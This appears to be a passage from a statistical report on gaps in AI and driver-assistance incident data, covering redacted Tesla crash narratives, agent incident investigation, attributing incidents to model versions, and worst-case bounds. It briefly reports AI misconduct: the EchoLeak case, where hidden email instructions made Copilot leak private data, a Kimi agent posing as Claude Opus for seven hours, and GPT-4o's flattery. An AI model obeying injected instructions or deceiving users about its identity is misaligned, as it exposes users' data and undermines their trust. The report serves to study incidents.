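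Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, gives more recent figures in *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026). It counted 3,763 Level 2 crashes reported by Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. It found that the severity was "Unknown" in the vast majority of them and that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9%. Even if every other company published all its narratives, about 85% of reported Level 2 crashes would still have no public narrative.

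Tesla's share is more certain than its total. NTSB also puts the share at about 85%, but counts only 2,439 Tesla reports up to December 2025. The 826 crashes that Electrek counts for the first half of 2026 explain most of the difference between the two totals, but leave about 500 unexplained. The two organisations may have combined reports or selected dates differently.

The narrative is often the only field that explains what the car and the driver did, so redacting it removes much of the evidence about cause. Companies can choose whether to claim that the narrative is confidential business information. Electrek found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. It reported separately that Tesla itself has published the narratives for 17 crashes in its robotaxi tests. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever,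 be confidential.

Even redacted crash reports can reveal that driver assistance was involved when news coverage did not. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* uses the remaining fields, such as time, city and vehicle, to match reports to crashes covered in the local press. By October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes whose original coverage did not mention driver assistance. In one, in Moraine, Ohio, news outlets described the car only as "a sedan". Someone compiling a database from news articles would have had no reason to include these crashes.

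The matches do not establish that driver assistance caused the deaths. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Tesla that had stopped in a highway lane with driver assistance on. Either the system or the driver might have stopped the car, and the public report does not show which.

#### Unequal access to vehicle data

NHTSA warns analysts not to assume that its data are representative of all crashes. Differences in telemetry, the data that cars send to their manufacturers, affect both which crashes get reported and which fields get filled in. Level 2 cars usually belong to private owners, and a manufacturer without telemetry may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

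The reporting figures are consistent with this warning. The NTSB found that nine carmakers had each reported fewer than ten Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. Telemetry was the source of about 74% of all reports, and 95% of those came from Tesla. But other carmakers also sell cars with Level 2 technology. A study of nine of them found that 54% of their 2023 models had automatic lane centring, which makes a car capable of Level 2 driving when combined with adaptive cruise control.

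Ford's telemetry did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Three of Ford's 35 reports, or 9%, involved deaths. That share may be high only because a manufacturer that relies on customers, journalists and investigators is more likely to hear about a fatal crash than a minor one, so it isn't a reliable basis for comparing the safety of Ford's system with Tesla's.

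NTSB (2026) has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes and to record driver alerts and system faults. Crash notification would reduce differences in whose crashes get counted. Recorded alerts and faults would provide evidence about whether the system contributed to a crash.

These gaps limit what an analyst can do with the data. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to predict injury severity, excludes records with invalid injury labels or other missing variables, leaving 1,477 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Such vehicles usually have good telemetry, but dropping incomplete records from the Level 2 data would remove most of Tesla's crashes, and with them most of the industry's. The correction for verification bias would not work either, because it requires the severity of every incident, including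 those nobody investigated.

### What an investigator of an AI agent needs

AI agents use tools such as web browsers, email accounts and payment systems, so an investigator has to examine more than the model's final answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three types. System factors come from development and design, such as poor training data or a weak filter. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable failures in how the agent handles information, chooses a course of action or carries it out. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

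To distinguish these causes, investigators need three kinds of information, some of which is too sensitive for a public report:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs or their non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning traces, with times |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, records of changes, secure access to the system |
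| Tools | Which tools and versions the agent had, and what they allowed it to do | What the agent tried to do, what the tools returned, any errors |

Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private information. Public information shows that Copilot's safeguards failed to stop the attack, but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures could need different fixes.

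The model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working through a task, might help distinguish between possible causes. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that the trace does not always match the process that produced the answer.

An investigator who has the right version, settings and inputs can also run the agent again. Removing the malicious email and repeating the task many times would show how often the agent leaks the data without it. This comes closer to testing the third claim than is possible in most incidents, but it tests only the software and cannot show what a person would have done without the agent.

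A developer with full access to its records may still be unable to determine what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had all the records but could say only that several changes that had each seemed beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents were reported after a mean delay of 170 days. After a delay that long, logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

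Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, and say that severity could justify giving investigators deeper access. This is a sensible use of limited resources, but it would make causes better known for severe incidents than for minor ones, a source of verification bias. Analysts could correct for this by reweighting if investigators also examined some minor incidents. Otherwise, analysts can't estimate how often AI causes minor harm, however they weight the data.

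## Can model versions be compared when many reports name no version?

An analyst can use incident reports to tell which of two model versions has the lower incident rate only if the answer stays the same under every plausible way of filling in the missing versions. The analyst also needs to know how much people used each version. Both conditions are hard to meet, because many reports name only a product, such as ChatGPT, or no product at all.

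Newer versions don't necessarily do less harm. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of AI in legal research, cites evidence that invented citations did not become steadily rarer over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

### What counts as a version

A model's name describes only part of the system that someone uses. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact version of both the model and the system around it, so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system and try to reproduce them. A full description has five parts:

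| Part | What it covers | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family and size | Anthropic sells smaller (Haiku) and larger (Opus) Claude models |
| Dated release | The exact update in use | The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering did not change the model's name |
| System instructions | Text that the developer adds to each conversation | In May 2025 a change led xAI's chatbot Grok to raise alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
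| Tools | Accounts and software the system can use, and the code that connects them | An agent with access to a user's email can leak it |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections | Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot after researchers reported it |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which of the versions they tested had all the safeguards of the released product.

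Versions can change quickly even if we count only named releases. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers rule-breaking by 44 model versions, including six versions of the Chinese model Kimi dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

The comparison determines how precisely an analyst needs to define a version. The analyst must know which system instructions were in force during each incident to find out whether new instructions reduced harm. A comparison of two model releases can use broader groups if the instructions and safeguards did not also change. Narrower definitions leave fewer incidents in each group and more reports that the analyst cannot assign to any group.

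### Why reports give only a product name

Most databases have no field for the model version. *The Agent Incident Registry*, like AIID and AIAAIC, has none in its published coding scheme, and it lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 records. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by type of output, harm, people affected and failure, but not by version. They had only public information, so they could not examine the systems' components.

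The person reporting an incident may not know which model answered, because some apps run on another company's model and some agents pass work to other models. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who asked a Kimi agent to start Claude Opus. The agent failed, then posed as Opus for seven hours. If the user had reported a harmful answer from those hours, they would probably have blamed the wrong developer's model.

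Even researchers who choose which chatbot to test often don't record the version. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies found in an October 2023 search, and only one of them fully described the version it tested.

In other cases the company knows the version but withholds it. From 2023, NHTSA's crash data had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions of the driving automation. Each had one flag for "unknown" and another for a confidentiality claim, so analysts could tell whether a company did not know the version or was keeping it private. Under the rules in force since June 2025, the automation version is still one of three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

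### How many records name a version

No published study appears to have measured what share of AI incident records identify a version. The closest figures come from court cases about invented citations and cover only whether anyone named the tool. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers' filings contained errors attributed to AI. The tool was identified in only 34 (30%) of them. Half of those 34 involved ChatGPT, a category that combined all its versions and an app built on it.

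Pfefferkorn's cases came from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin. It lists the tool in *Mata v. Avianca* as "ChatGPT", with no version, and the tool in a 2024 Hawaii case as "Unidentified". Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that no particular model was identified in most incidents.

A small count is possible from *Scheming in the wild*. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents in posts on the social network X in which AI systems appeared to deceive users or act against their wishes. They summarise 26 different incidents in a table of examples:

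| What the summary names | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A specific version (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT 5.2 Thinking) | 2 |
| Only a model family or a developer's product, such as Gemini | 12 |
| No model, though some name the agent software | 12 |

The summaries name a version in 8% of these examples. This is not an estimate for all AI incidents, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate types of behaviour. The original posts may also name versions that the summaries leave out.

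### Who can name the version

Developers can look up the version in their own records, while users and journalists usually depend on what a product displays. Versions are therefore likely to be known mainly for incidents that developers disclose or courts examine closely. Many court cases do not identify the version. For example, a judge can punish a lawyer for citing invented cases without finding out which model produced them. Both sides have more reason to establish the version in a lawsuit against a developer.

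Missing version names can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose versions A and B each cause 100 incidents, but the developer monitors B more closely because it is new, so reports name the version in 60 of B's incidents and only 30 of A's. B will appear to have caused twice as many incidents as A. The opposite could happen if the developer readily names an old version, to show that it has since fixed the problem, but says little about the current one.

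Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its data. A ranking based on named incidents could therefore penalise the most open developer.

### Two versions and 60 unnamed reports

In this invented example, versions A and B have had equal use. Reports name A in 40 incidents and B in 30. Another 60 incidents involved either A or B, but the reports do not identify which.

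| How the 60 unnamed incidents divide | A's total | B's total | B's rate relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All involved A | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| In the same proportions as the named ones | 74 | 56 | 0.75 |
| All involved B | 40 | 90 | 2.25 |

The data do not show which version is safer. Complete-case analysis gives a ratio of 0.75, which suggests that B's rate is a quarter lower, but the worst-case bounds on the true ratio are 0.30 and 2.25. The two rates would be equal if 35 of the unnamed incidents involved B.

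Now suppose that 40 of the 60 happened before B's release. Those must have involved A, which leaves only 20 unassigned:

| How the remaining 20 divide | A's total | B's total | B's rate relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All involved A | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| All involved B | 80 | 50 | 0.63 |

B has the lower rate in both cases and in every case between them. The complete-case answer of 0.75 is now outside the possible range. It was too high because reports named A in at most half of A's incidents but named B in at least 60% of B's.

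This conclusion assumes that the two versions had equal use and equal reporting. Equal use means equal total use over the whole period, so B must have been used more heavily after its release to catch up with A. Equal reporting means that the same share of each version's incidents reached the database. If B had only half as much use as A, or if its incidents were only half as likely to reach the database, both ends of the range would double, to 0.60 and 1.25, and the analyst could no longer tell which version was safer.

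Incidents are probably not reported equally for both versions when B is new, because reporting delays can leave many of its recent incidents out of the database. An analyst could reduce this problem by waiting for late reports, or by counting only incidents reported within a fixed time of happening, such as six months, and excluding any that happened less than six months ago.

### Recovering versions from dates

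A release log lists when a developer introduced, changed and withdrew each version. An analyst can rule out some versions by comparing the log with incident dates, but needs to know which event each date refers to.

An article published before B's release cannot describe an incident involving B, unless some people had early access. This holds even if the incident's date is missing. An article published after the release is less informative, because the incident may have happened months earlier. When AIID's editors use the date of a lawsuit or article in place of an unknown incident date, a date before B's release can rule out B, but a later date cannot rule out A.

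Old versions also often remain available after a new release, so an incident's date may fit several versions, as in the Zürich knife attack. If A had been withdrawn on the day B was released, any incident known to have happened later would have involved B. In the example, B's relative rate would then be 0.63 instead of a range.

A log that lists only model releases will miss other changes, such as an edit to Grok's system instructions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record changes to the model's training, the surrounding code and other components.

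### Saved outputs and developer records

Saved outputs sometimes identify a version that the report omits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected screenshots and public links to chatbot conversations, and they consider the links more reliable because users can fake screenshots but cannot alter the links. A model's own statement about its identity is weak evidence, as the Kimi case shows.

An investigator could also give the same prompt to each possible version and see which ones reproduce the failure. This works best when the failure is distinctive and the investigator can restore the original settings. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so one matching answer doesn't prove which version was responsible. The developer may also have withdrawn that version.

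The most direct way to identify a missing version is to ask the developer. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the relevant logs if it has kept them.

An analyst can sometimes compare two versions without identifying the version involved in every incident. In the example without dates, B would have the lower rate if developer records showed that 26 of the 60 unnamed incidents involved A, regardless of which version the other 34 involved. If the records instead showed that 36 involved B, A would have the lower rate.

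Partial answers are risky if the developer chooses which incidents to look up. Worst-case bounds remain valid as long as the answers are true, because the bounds allow for every possible version in the remaining incidents. But the analyst should not assume that the remaining incidents resemble those the developer chose to identify.

### Why usage figures matter

Without usage figures, a count of incidents can reflect a version's popularity more than its safety. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. It warns that one company may report more crashes because it runs more vehicles for more miles. *The Agent Incident Registry* also lacks usage figures, so it does not support rankings of companies.

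Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, nearly five times as many. They suggest that AI systems may have become more likely to misbehave, people may have used agents more, or users may have posted better evidence. Monthly usage data for each version would help separate the first two explanations.

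Analysts should measure usage in units that reflect the opportunity for harm. Miles driven work for comparing driving systems, and completed tasks may work for comparing coding agents. Even when two versions complete the same number of tasks, the comparison can be misleading if customers give the new version harder work or access to more sensitive files. Analysts should then compare the versions separately on each type of task, which requires usage figures for each version by task type.

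Researchers can compare known versions by testing them under the same conditions, which requires neither the version names missing from incident reports nor usage figures. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* used this approach, accessing every version through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. But the sample could include only versions that OpenRouter still offered. Models accessed this way may also lack the system instructions used in the developer's own chatbot, so they may behave differently in tests than they do for ordinary users. Tests also can't measure how much harm each version caused in use.

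### Comparing severity as well as numbers

A version can have fewer incidents but a larger share of severe ones. Suppose the incidents in the dated example have these severities:

| | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Version still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Severe incidents | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Severe share | 10% | 20% | 20% |

A user's risk of severe harm appears lower with version B than with version A, because the two had equal use and A has more severe incidents. This is compatible with B's incidents being twice as likely to be severe among those with an assigned version. An update that prevents many minor failures can raise the share of incidents that are severe, even if it also prevents some severe ones.

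B has the lower rate of incidents overall, but the data do not show which version has the lower rate of severe incidents, because four severe incidents have no known version. If all four involved A, B's rate of severe incidents is 0.50 times A's (6 against 12). If all four involved B, it is 1.25 times A's (10 against 8).

Blank severity fields would widen this range, because an incident could then be missing its version, its severity or both. The analyst also needs to rate both versions' incidents on the same severity scale and compare records of the same age.

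## What follows from the data without assuming why fields are blank?

Without any assumption about why severity is blank, the example table shows that between 8.5% and 48.5% of the 1,000 reported incidents were severe. These figures are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest percentages that any way of filling in the blanks could give. The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach in 1989, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) explains its logic. Economists call an answer "partially identified" when data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

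### Calculating the bounds

The calculation for the example table takes three steps:

1. Count the reports recorded as severe. There are 85.
2. Suppose that none of the 400 blank reports is severe. The severe share is then 85 out of 1,000, or 8.5%.
3. Suppose that all 400 are severe. The share is then 485 out of 1,000, or 48.5%.

The same result follows from the formula for the true share, t = (1 − m) × r + m × b. The data give the blank share m (40%) and the severe share among recorded reports r (14.2%), but they say nothing about the severe share among blank reports b, except that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives:

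(1 − m) × r ≤ t ≤ (1 − m) × r + m

The upper bound exceeds the lower one by m, the share of fields that are blank. Here 40% are blank, so the range is 40 percentage points wide.

An analyst can also calculate bounds for each source. The severe share is between 16.7% and 33.3% for official reports, and between 5% and 55% for news reports. Among reports with a recorded severity, official ones are severe twice as often as news ones (20% against 10%). But the two ranges overlap, so an analyst can't conclude from the data alone that a larger share of official reports are severe. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to calculate bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people do not answer.

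The bounds assume that the recorded values are correct. If 100 of the 515 reports marked "not severe" are disguised blanks, the upper bound should be 58.5%. An analyst therefore needs to look for disguised blanks before calculating the range.

### Why more reports do not narrow the range

Collecting more reports doesn't narrow the range if the proportions stay the same. With 10,000 reports, 850 would be recorded as severe and 4,000 would be blank, so the range would still run from 8.5% to 48.5%. Manski argues more generally that only better data can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

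Finding the severity of 100 of the 400 blank reports would narrow the range from 40 points to 30, whatever the answers were, while adding 1,000 new reports with the same share of blanks would leave it at 40. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, treat this choice as a problem of dividing a budget between collecting more records and better ones.

### Adding the uncertainty from chance

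Worst-case bounds account for uncertainty from the blank fields, whereas a confidence interval accounts for chance in which incidents an analyst happened to sample and shrinks as the sample grows. If the question concerns only these 1,000 reports, there is no sampling and the bounds are exact.

If the 1,000 reports are a random sample from a larger set, the analyst has to allow for both. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish two ways to do this, which give slightly different results for the example table:

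| What the interval should contain 95% of the time | Interval |
|---|---|
| The whole range between the two bounds | 6.8% to 51.6% |
| The true severe share | 7.0% to 51.1% |

The interval for the true share is narrower because the true share can be close to only one end of the range. If it is near 48.5%, the lower end of the interval will almost certainly be below it, so the analyst can allow the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The analyst therefore extends each bound by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

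That shortcut fails when hardly any fields are blank, because the two bounds are so close together that the interval could miss the true share on either side. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier that rises smoothly from 1.645 to 1.96 as the blanks disappear. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) finds that their general result relies on an unstated assumption about how precisely an analyst can estimate the width of the range, and proposes an alternative. With 40% of the fields blank, the refinement makes no practical difference.

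Chance widens the interval by only 1.5 points at the lower end and 2.6 at the upper end, while the blank fields account for 40 points. With 100,000 reports, the interval would be 8.4% to 48.8%.

Some readers want one estimate and one margin of error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) suggests a margin for election polls based on the largest error that sampling and nonresponse together could produce (the square root of the maximum mean squared error). In the example table, this margin is about 34 points for the complete-case estimate of 14.2%, because the true share could be as high as 48.5%. It is about 20 points for the midpoint of the range, 28.5%. The usual margin for the complete-case estimate is 2.8 points because it covers only sampling error.

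None of these intervals covers incidents that nobody reported. They also assume random sampling, which AI incident databases do not do.

### What one assumption adds

An analyst who knows something about the blank reports can narrow the range without claiming to know exactly how many of them are severe. A one-sided assumption specifies only a direction. For example, the analyst might assume that blank reports are severe at least as often as recorded ones from the same kind of source. Under that assumption, at least 10 of the 50 blank official reports and at least 35 of the 350 blank news reports are severe, which raises the lower bound to 13.0%.

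| Assumption about blank reports, compared with recorded ones from the same source | Severe share | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% to 48.5% | 40.0 |
| Severe at least as often | 13.0% to 48.5% | 35.5 |
| Severe at most as often | 8.5% to 13.0% | 4.5 |
| At least as often for official reports, at most as often for news reports | 9.5% to 17.0% | 7.5 |
| Severe exactly as often (missing at random) | 13.0% | 0 |

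Assuming that blank reports are severe at most as often as recorded ones narrows the range far more than assuming they are severe at least as often, because recorded reports are rarely severe. The first assumption rules out any severity rate among blank reports above 10% or 20%, depending on the source, so it needs better support.

The mixed assumption may be the most realistic in the table, since journalists seldom omit serious harm and open investigations can leave official fields blank. Both halves are untested, but a reader can see how each affects the result and reject either if it seems wrong.

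Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility," stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. He thinks the missing-at-random assumption is rarely credible for data that did not come from an experiment.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used a one-sided assumption to narrow the range of possible infection rates early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, New York had tested about 1.7% of its population, so the worst-case range for the share of people infected was more than 98 percentage points wide. Under published testing rules, tests went mainly to people with symptoms or a known contact, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. With this assumption and another about the accuracy of the tests, the range narrowed to between 0.8% and 64.5%, which was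 still wide.

Knowing how some blanks arose can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies HIV data from Malawi, in which some results were missing only because of careless data collection. If those blanks are unrelated to HIV status, the bounds narrow even when the reasons for the other blanks are unknown.

In the example table, suppose that annotators worked through the 700 news reports in random order and ran out of time with 210 left. Of the 490 they reviewed, they rated 350 and could not tell how severe the other 140 were. The 210 should resemble the 490, apart from chance differences, so the analyst can calculate the news range from the 490 alone. That range narrows from 5% to 55% down to 7.1% to 35.7%, and the range for all 1,000 reports becomes 10% to 35%. The analyst cannot do this calculation if the database stores "not yet reviewed"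 and "unknown" as the same blank.

Random assignment of reports to annotators can also help. Suppose two annotators each received 500 of the 1,000 reports at random:

| | Severe | Not severe | Blank | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 55 | 245 | 200 | 11% to 51% |
| Second annotator | 30 | 270 | 200 | 6% to 46% |

If both annotators' ratings are correct, the true share should be about the same in each half, so it must lie in both ranges, between 11% and 46%. Manski calls this an intersection bound. Intersecting the ranges for official and news reports in the same way would be unsafe, because there is good reason to think they differ in severity.

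### Why an average loss may have no upper limit

Worst-case bounds work for the share of incidents that are severe because each report with a blank severity field can add at most one severe incident. They also work for ranked severity scales, such as the AI Incident Tracker ratings that Giudici and colleagues analyse, because an analyst can bound the share of incidents at or above any level.

Financial losses have no fixed maximum. Suppose a database contains 101 incidents, and the 61 with a recorded loss average $50,000. If the other 40 cost nothing, the average over all 101 is about $30,000. But if one of them cost $10 billion, the average is at least $99 million, and a larger loss would raise it further. Manski notes that without a limit on the possible values, data with blanks cannot bound an average. This example has a lower bound of about $30,000 only because a loss cannot be negative.

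An analyst can get around this by assuming a maximum loss or by reporting the median. If no blank incident cost more than $1 million, the average is at most about $426,000, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum. The median is the middle loss when all 101 are ranked by size. If all 40 unknown losses are smaller than the recorded ones, it is the 11th smallest recorded loss. If they are all larger, it is the 51st smallest. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends the method for this kind of statistic.

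### Chatbots and self-harm

Bounding the total amount of harm is harder than bounding a share of records, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. A database can supply a lower limit but no upper one. Mengesha and colleagues therefore combine database counts with other evidence, which they sort into four tiers:

| Tier | Method | When they use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, such as crash reports to a regulator |
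| 2 | Combining partial sources | No single source is complete |
| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | Public figures do not support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstaining | The range is too wide or the experts do not agree |

A conclusion gets the confidence level of its weakest input. For example, a crash rate calculated from precise crash counts is still rough if the number of miles driven is a rough estimate.

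In their case study of US users who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching incidents in AIID for 2024, with a harm count of two. For 2025, they found 12, with a harm count of 10,014 to 110,025.

The jump came almost entirely from two composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The remaining matches were a third composite story, six cases involving individuals and three reports of safety tests.

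A database count is a minimum only if each unit in it is a confirmed case of the harm. The figure of 10,014 is a doubtful minimum because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may have received a good answer. The three individual cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD monitor for 2025 had a count of only four.

Both minimums are so far below the main estimates that the choice of minimum hardly affects the result. The main estimates are based on OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on its data about how often its models gave undesired responses, both applied to all chatbots.

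| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating".

### How the simulation reached 58.6%

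Mengesha and colleagues used a simulation to show how uncertain this classification is:

1. They gave each of the four estimates of harm and exposure an uncertainty factor, which was 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and twice the estimate.
2. The software drew a random value for each of the four quantities and calculated the changes in exposure and in harm per conversation.
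3. It classified the result. If exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, the trend was "mitigating". If both rose, it was "escalating". If either changed by less than about 5%, it was "unclassifiable".
4. It repeated this many times, counted the results and adjusted them for disagreement about direction.

With the published inputs, about 82% of the draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are too flat to classify. The adjustment then limits the combined weight of "mitigating" and "escalating" to roughly the difference between 82% and 14%, and moves the rest to "unclassifiable". The final weights are 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

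The adjustment has a reasonable purpose. If half the draws showed an upward trend and half a downward one, the direction should be reported as unknown, not as two equally likely trends. But because of the adjustment, 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots' responses improved, and most of the 31.6% comes from the adjustment rather than from flat draws.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty factors were rough judgements, and they offer no formal method for choosing them. The 5% band and the adjustment rule were also choices. These choices affect the results. With a factor of 3 for harm instead of 2, "mitigating" would fall to about 39%, and "unclassifiable" would rise to about 49% and become the most common result.

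The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although harmful conversations are a subset of relevant ones. In about 11% of draws for 2024, harmful conversations outnumber relevant ones, which is impossible. Both estimates use the same user numbers, so an error in those numbers would largely cancel out in harm per conversation. A better simulation would draw the number of relevant conversations and the share with a bad response, then multiply them.

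### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or when experts cannot agree. They treat the lack of an estimate as a finding because it shows where better data are needed.

For example, public sources document only a few US wrongful arrests a year after facial-recognition errors, while seven federal agencies made about 60,000 searches over several years. The number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between these figures, which differ by four orders of magnitude. State and local police, who make most of the searches, publish no full count. Mengesha and colleagues left the trend unclassified.

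They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial organisations, where a blank field was part of the problem. Verizon's annual reports on data breaches give these figures for the financial sector:

| | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches at organisations recorded as large | 117 | 50 |
| Breaches at organisations of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
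| Worst-case bounds for large organisations | 117 to 765 | 50 to 942 |

The recorded count fell by more than half, but abstaining was the right decision because the bounds allow anything from a 93% fall to an eightfold rise. Those bounds don't even account for breaches that Verizon never learned about.

However, a fixed threshold of 100 is only a convention. A range from 1,000 to 200,000 spans a factor of 200, which exceeds the threshold, but it is still enough to establish that there were more than 500 cases. The possible values for the severe share in the example table span less than a factor of six, but they don't establish whether the share is above 20%. An analyst who declines to give an estimate should still publish the range, because it may be enough to answer someone else's question.

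### Are wide bounds useful?

Many statisticians have thought that worst-case bounds are too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar approach to survey nonresponse in 1954, but Manski recounts that Cochran later judged the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also criticizes worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect because they often include zero and so do not show whether the treatment helps or harms.

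The criticism is fair if someone needs a precise figure, but dropping the bounds does not supply one. The complete-case interval for the example table, 11.4% to 17.0%, is narrower than the bounds of 8.5% to 48.5% only because it assumes that blank reports resemble recorded ones. A reader who sees only the narrower interval cannot tell how much it depends on that assumption.

Wide bounds can also rule out a commonly quoted figure. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died by 6 April 2020. Manski and Molinari's range for the death rate among everyone infected was 0.1% to 8.6%, so 12.5% was too high an estimate of that rate under any assumption they considered credible. In the example table, the bounds rule out both the claim that most reported incidents were severe and the claim that fewer than 5% were.

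How narrow the range needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator is considering an audit programme that is worth its cost only if more than 20% of the reported incidents were severe. If the regulator accepts the mixed assumption, the range is 9.5% to 17.0%, which is entirely below 20%, so the programme is not worth its cost. Without that assumption, the range includes values on both sides of 20%, so the regulator cannot tell from it whether the programme is worth its cost.

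Manski suggests using minimax regret in such cases, which means picking the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible if the truth had been known. If the regulator runs the programme and the true share is 8.5%, the regret is $11.5 million. If it doesn't run the programme and the true share is 48.5%, the regret is $28.5 million, so the regulator would run the programme under this rule. If the regulator can audit only some systems, with costs and benefits proportional to the share audited, auditing about 71% of them would reduce the largest possible regret to $8.2 million.

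This rule depends on the ends of the range, however unlikely they are. The $28.5 million figure applies only if all 400 blank reports were severe, and hardly anyone would believe that of the 350 news stories that mention no serious harm. A regulator with good reason to exclude that possibility should state the reason and recalculate the range before deciding.

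## How sensitive is a conclusion to the reasons fields are blank?

An analyst can test a conclusion about severity by first assuming that the blank values are missing at random, then assuming higher and higher odds of severe harm in the blank reports until the conclusion changes. For the example table, the missing-at-random assumption gives a severe share of 13.0%. The regulator's audit programme in the previous section is worth its cost only if that share is above 20%. The share would reach 20% if the odds of severe harm were about 3.2 times as high in blank reports as in recorded ones from the same kind of source.

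### Weighting the recorded reports

If severity is missing at random within each source, the recorded reports from a source can stand in for its blank ones. The database records severity for 250 of the 300 official reports, so each of those 250 counts as 300 ÷ 250 = 1.2 reports. It records severity for 350 of the 700 news reports, so each of those counts as 2.0. The estimated number of severe incidents is:

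50 × 1.2 + 35 × 2.0 = 130

That is 13.0% of the 1,000 reports. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because each weight is 1 divided by the source's recording rate. The result is lower than the complete-case figure of 14.2% because news reports, which are less often severe, make up 70% of all reports but only 58% of those with a recorded severity.

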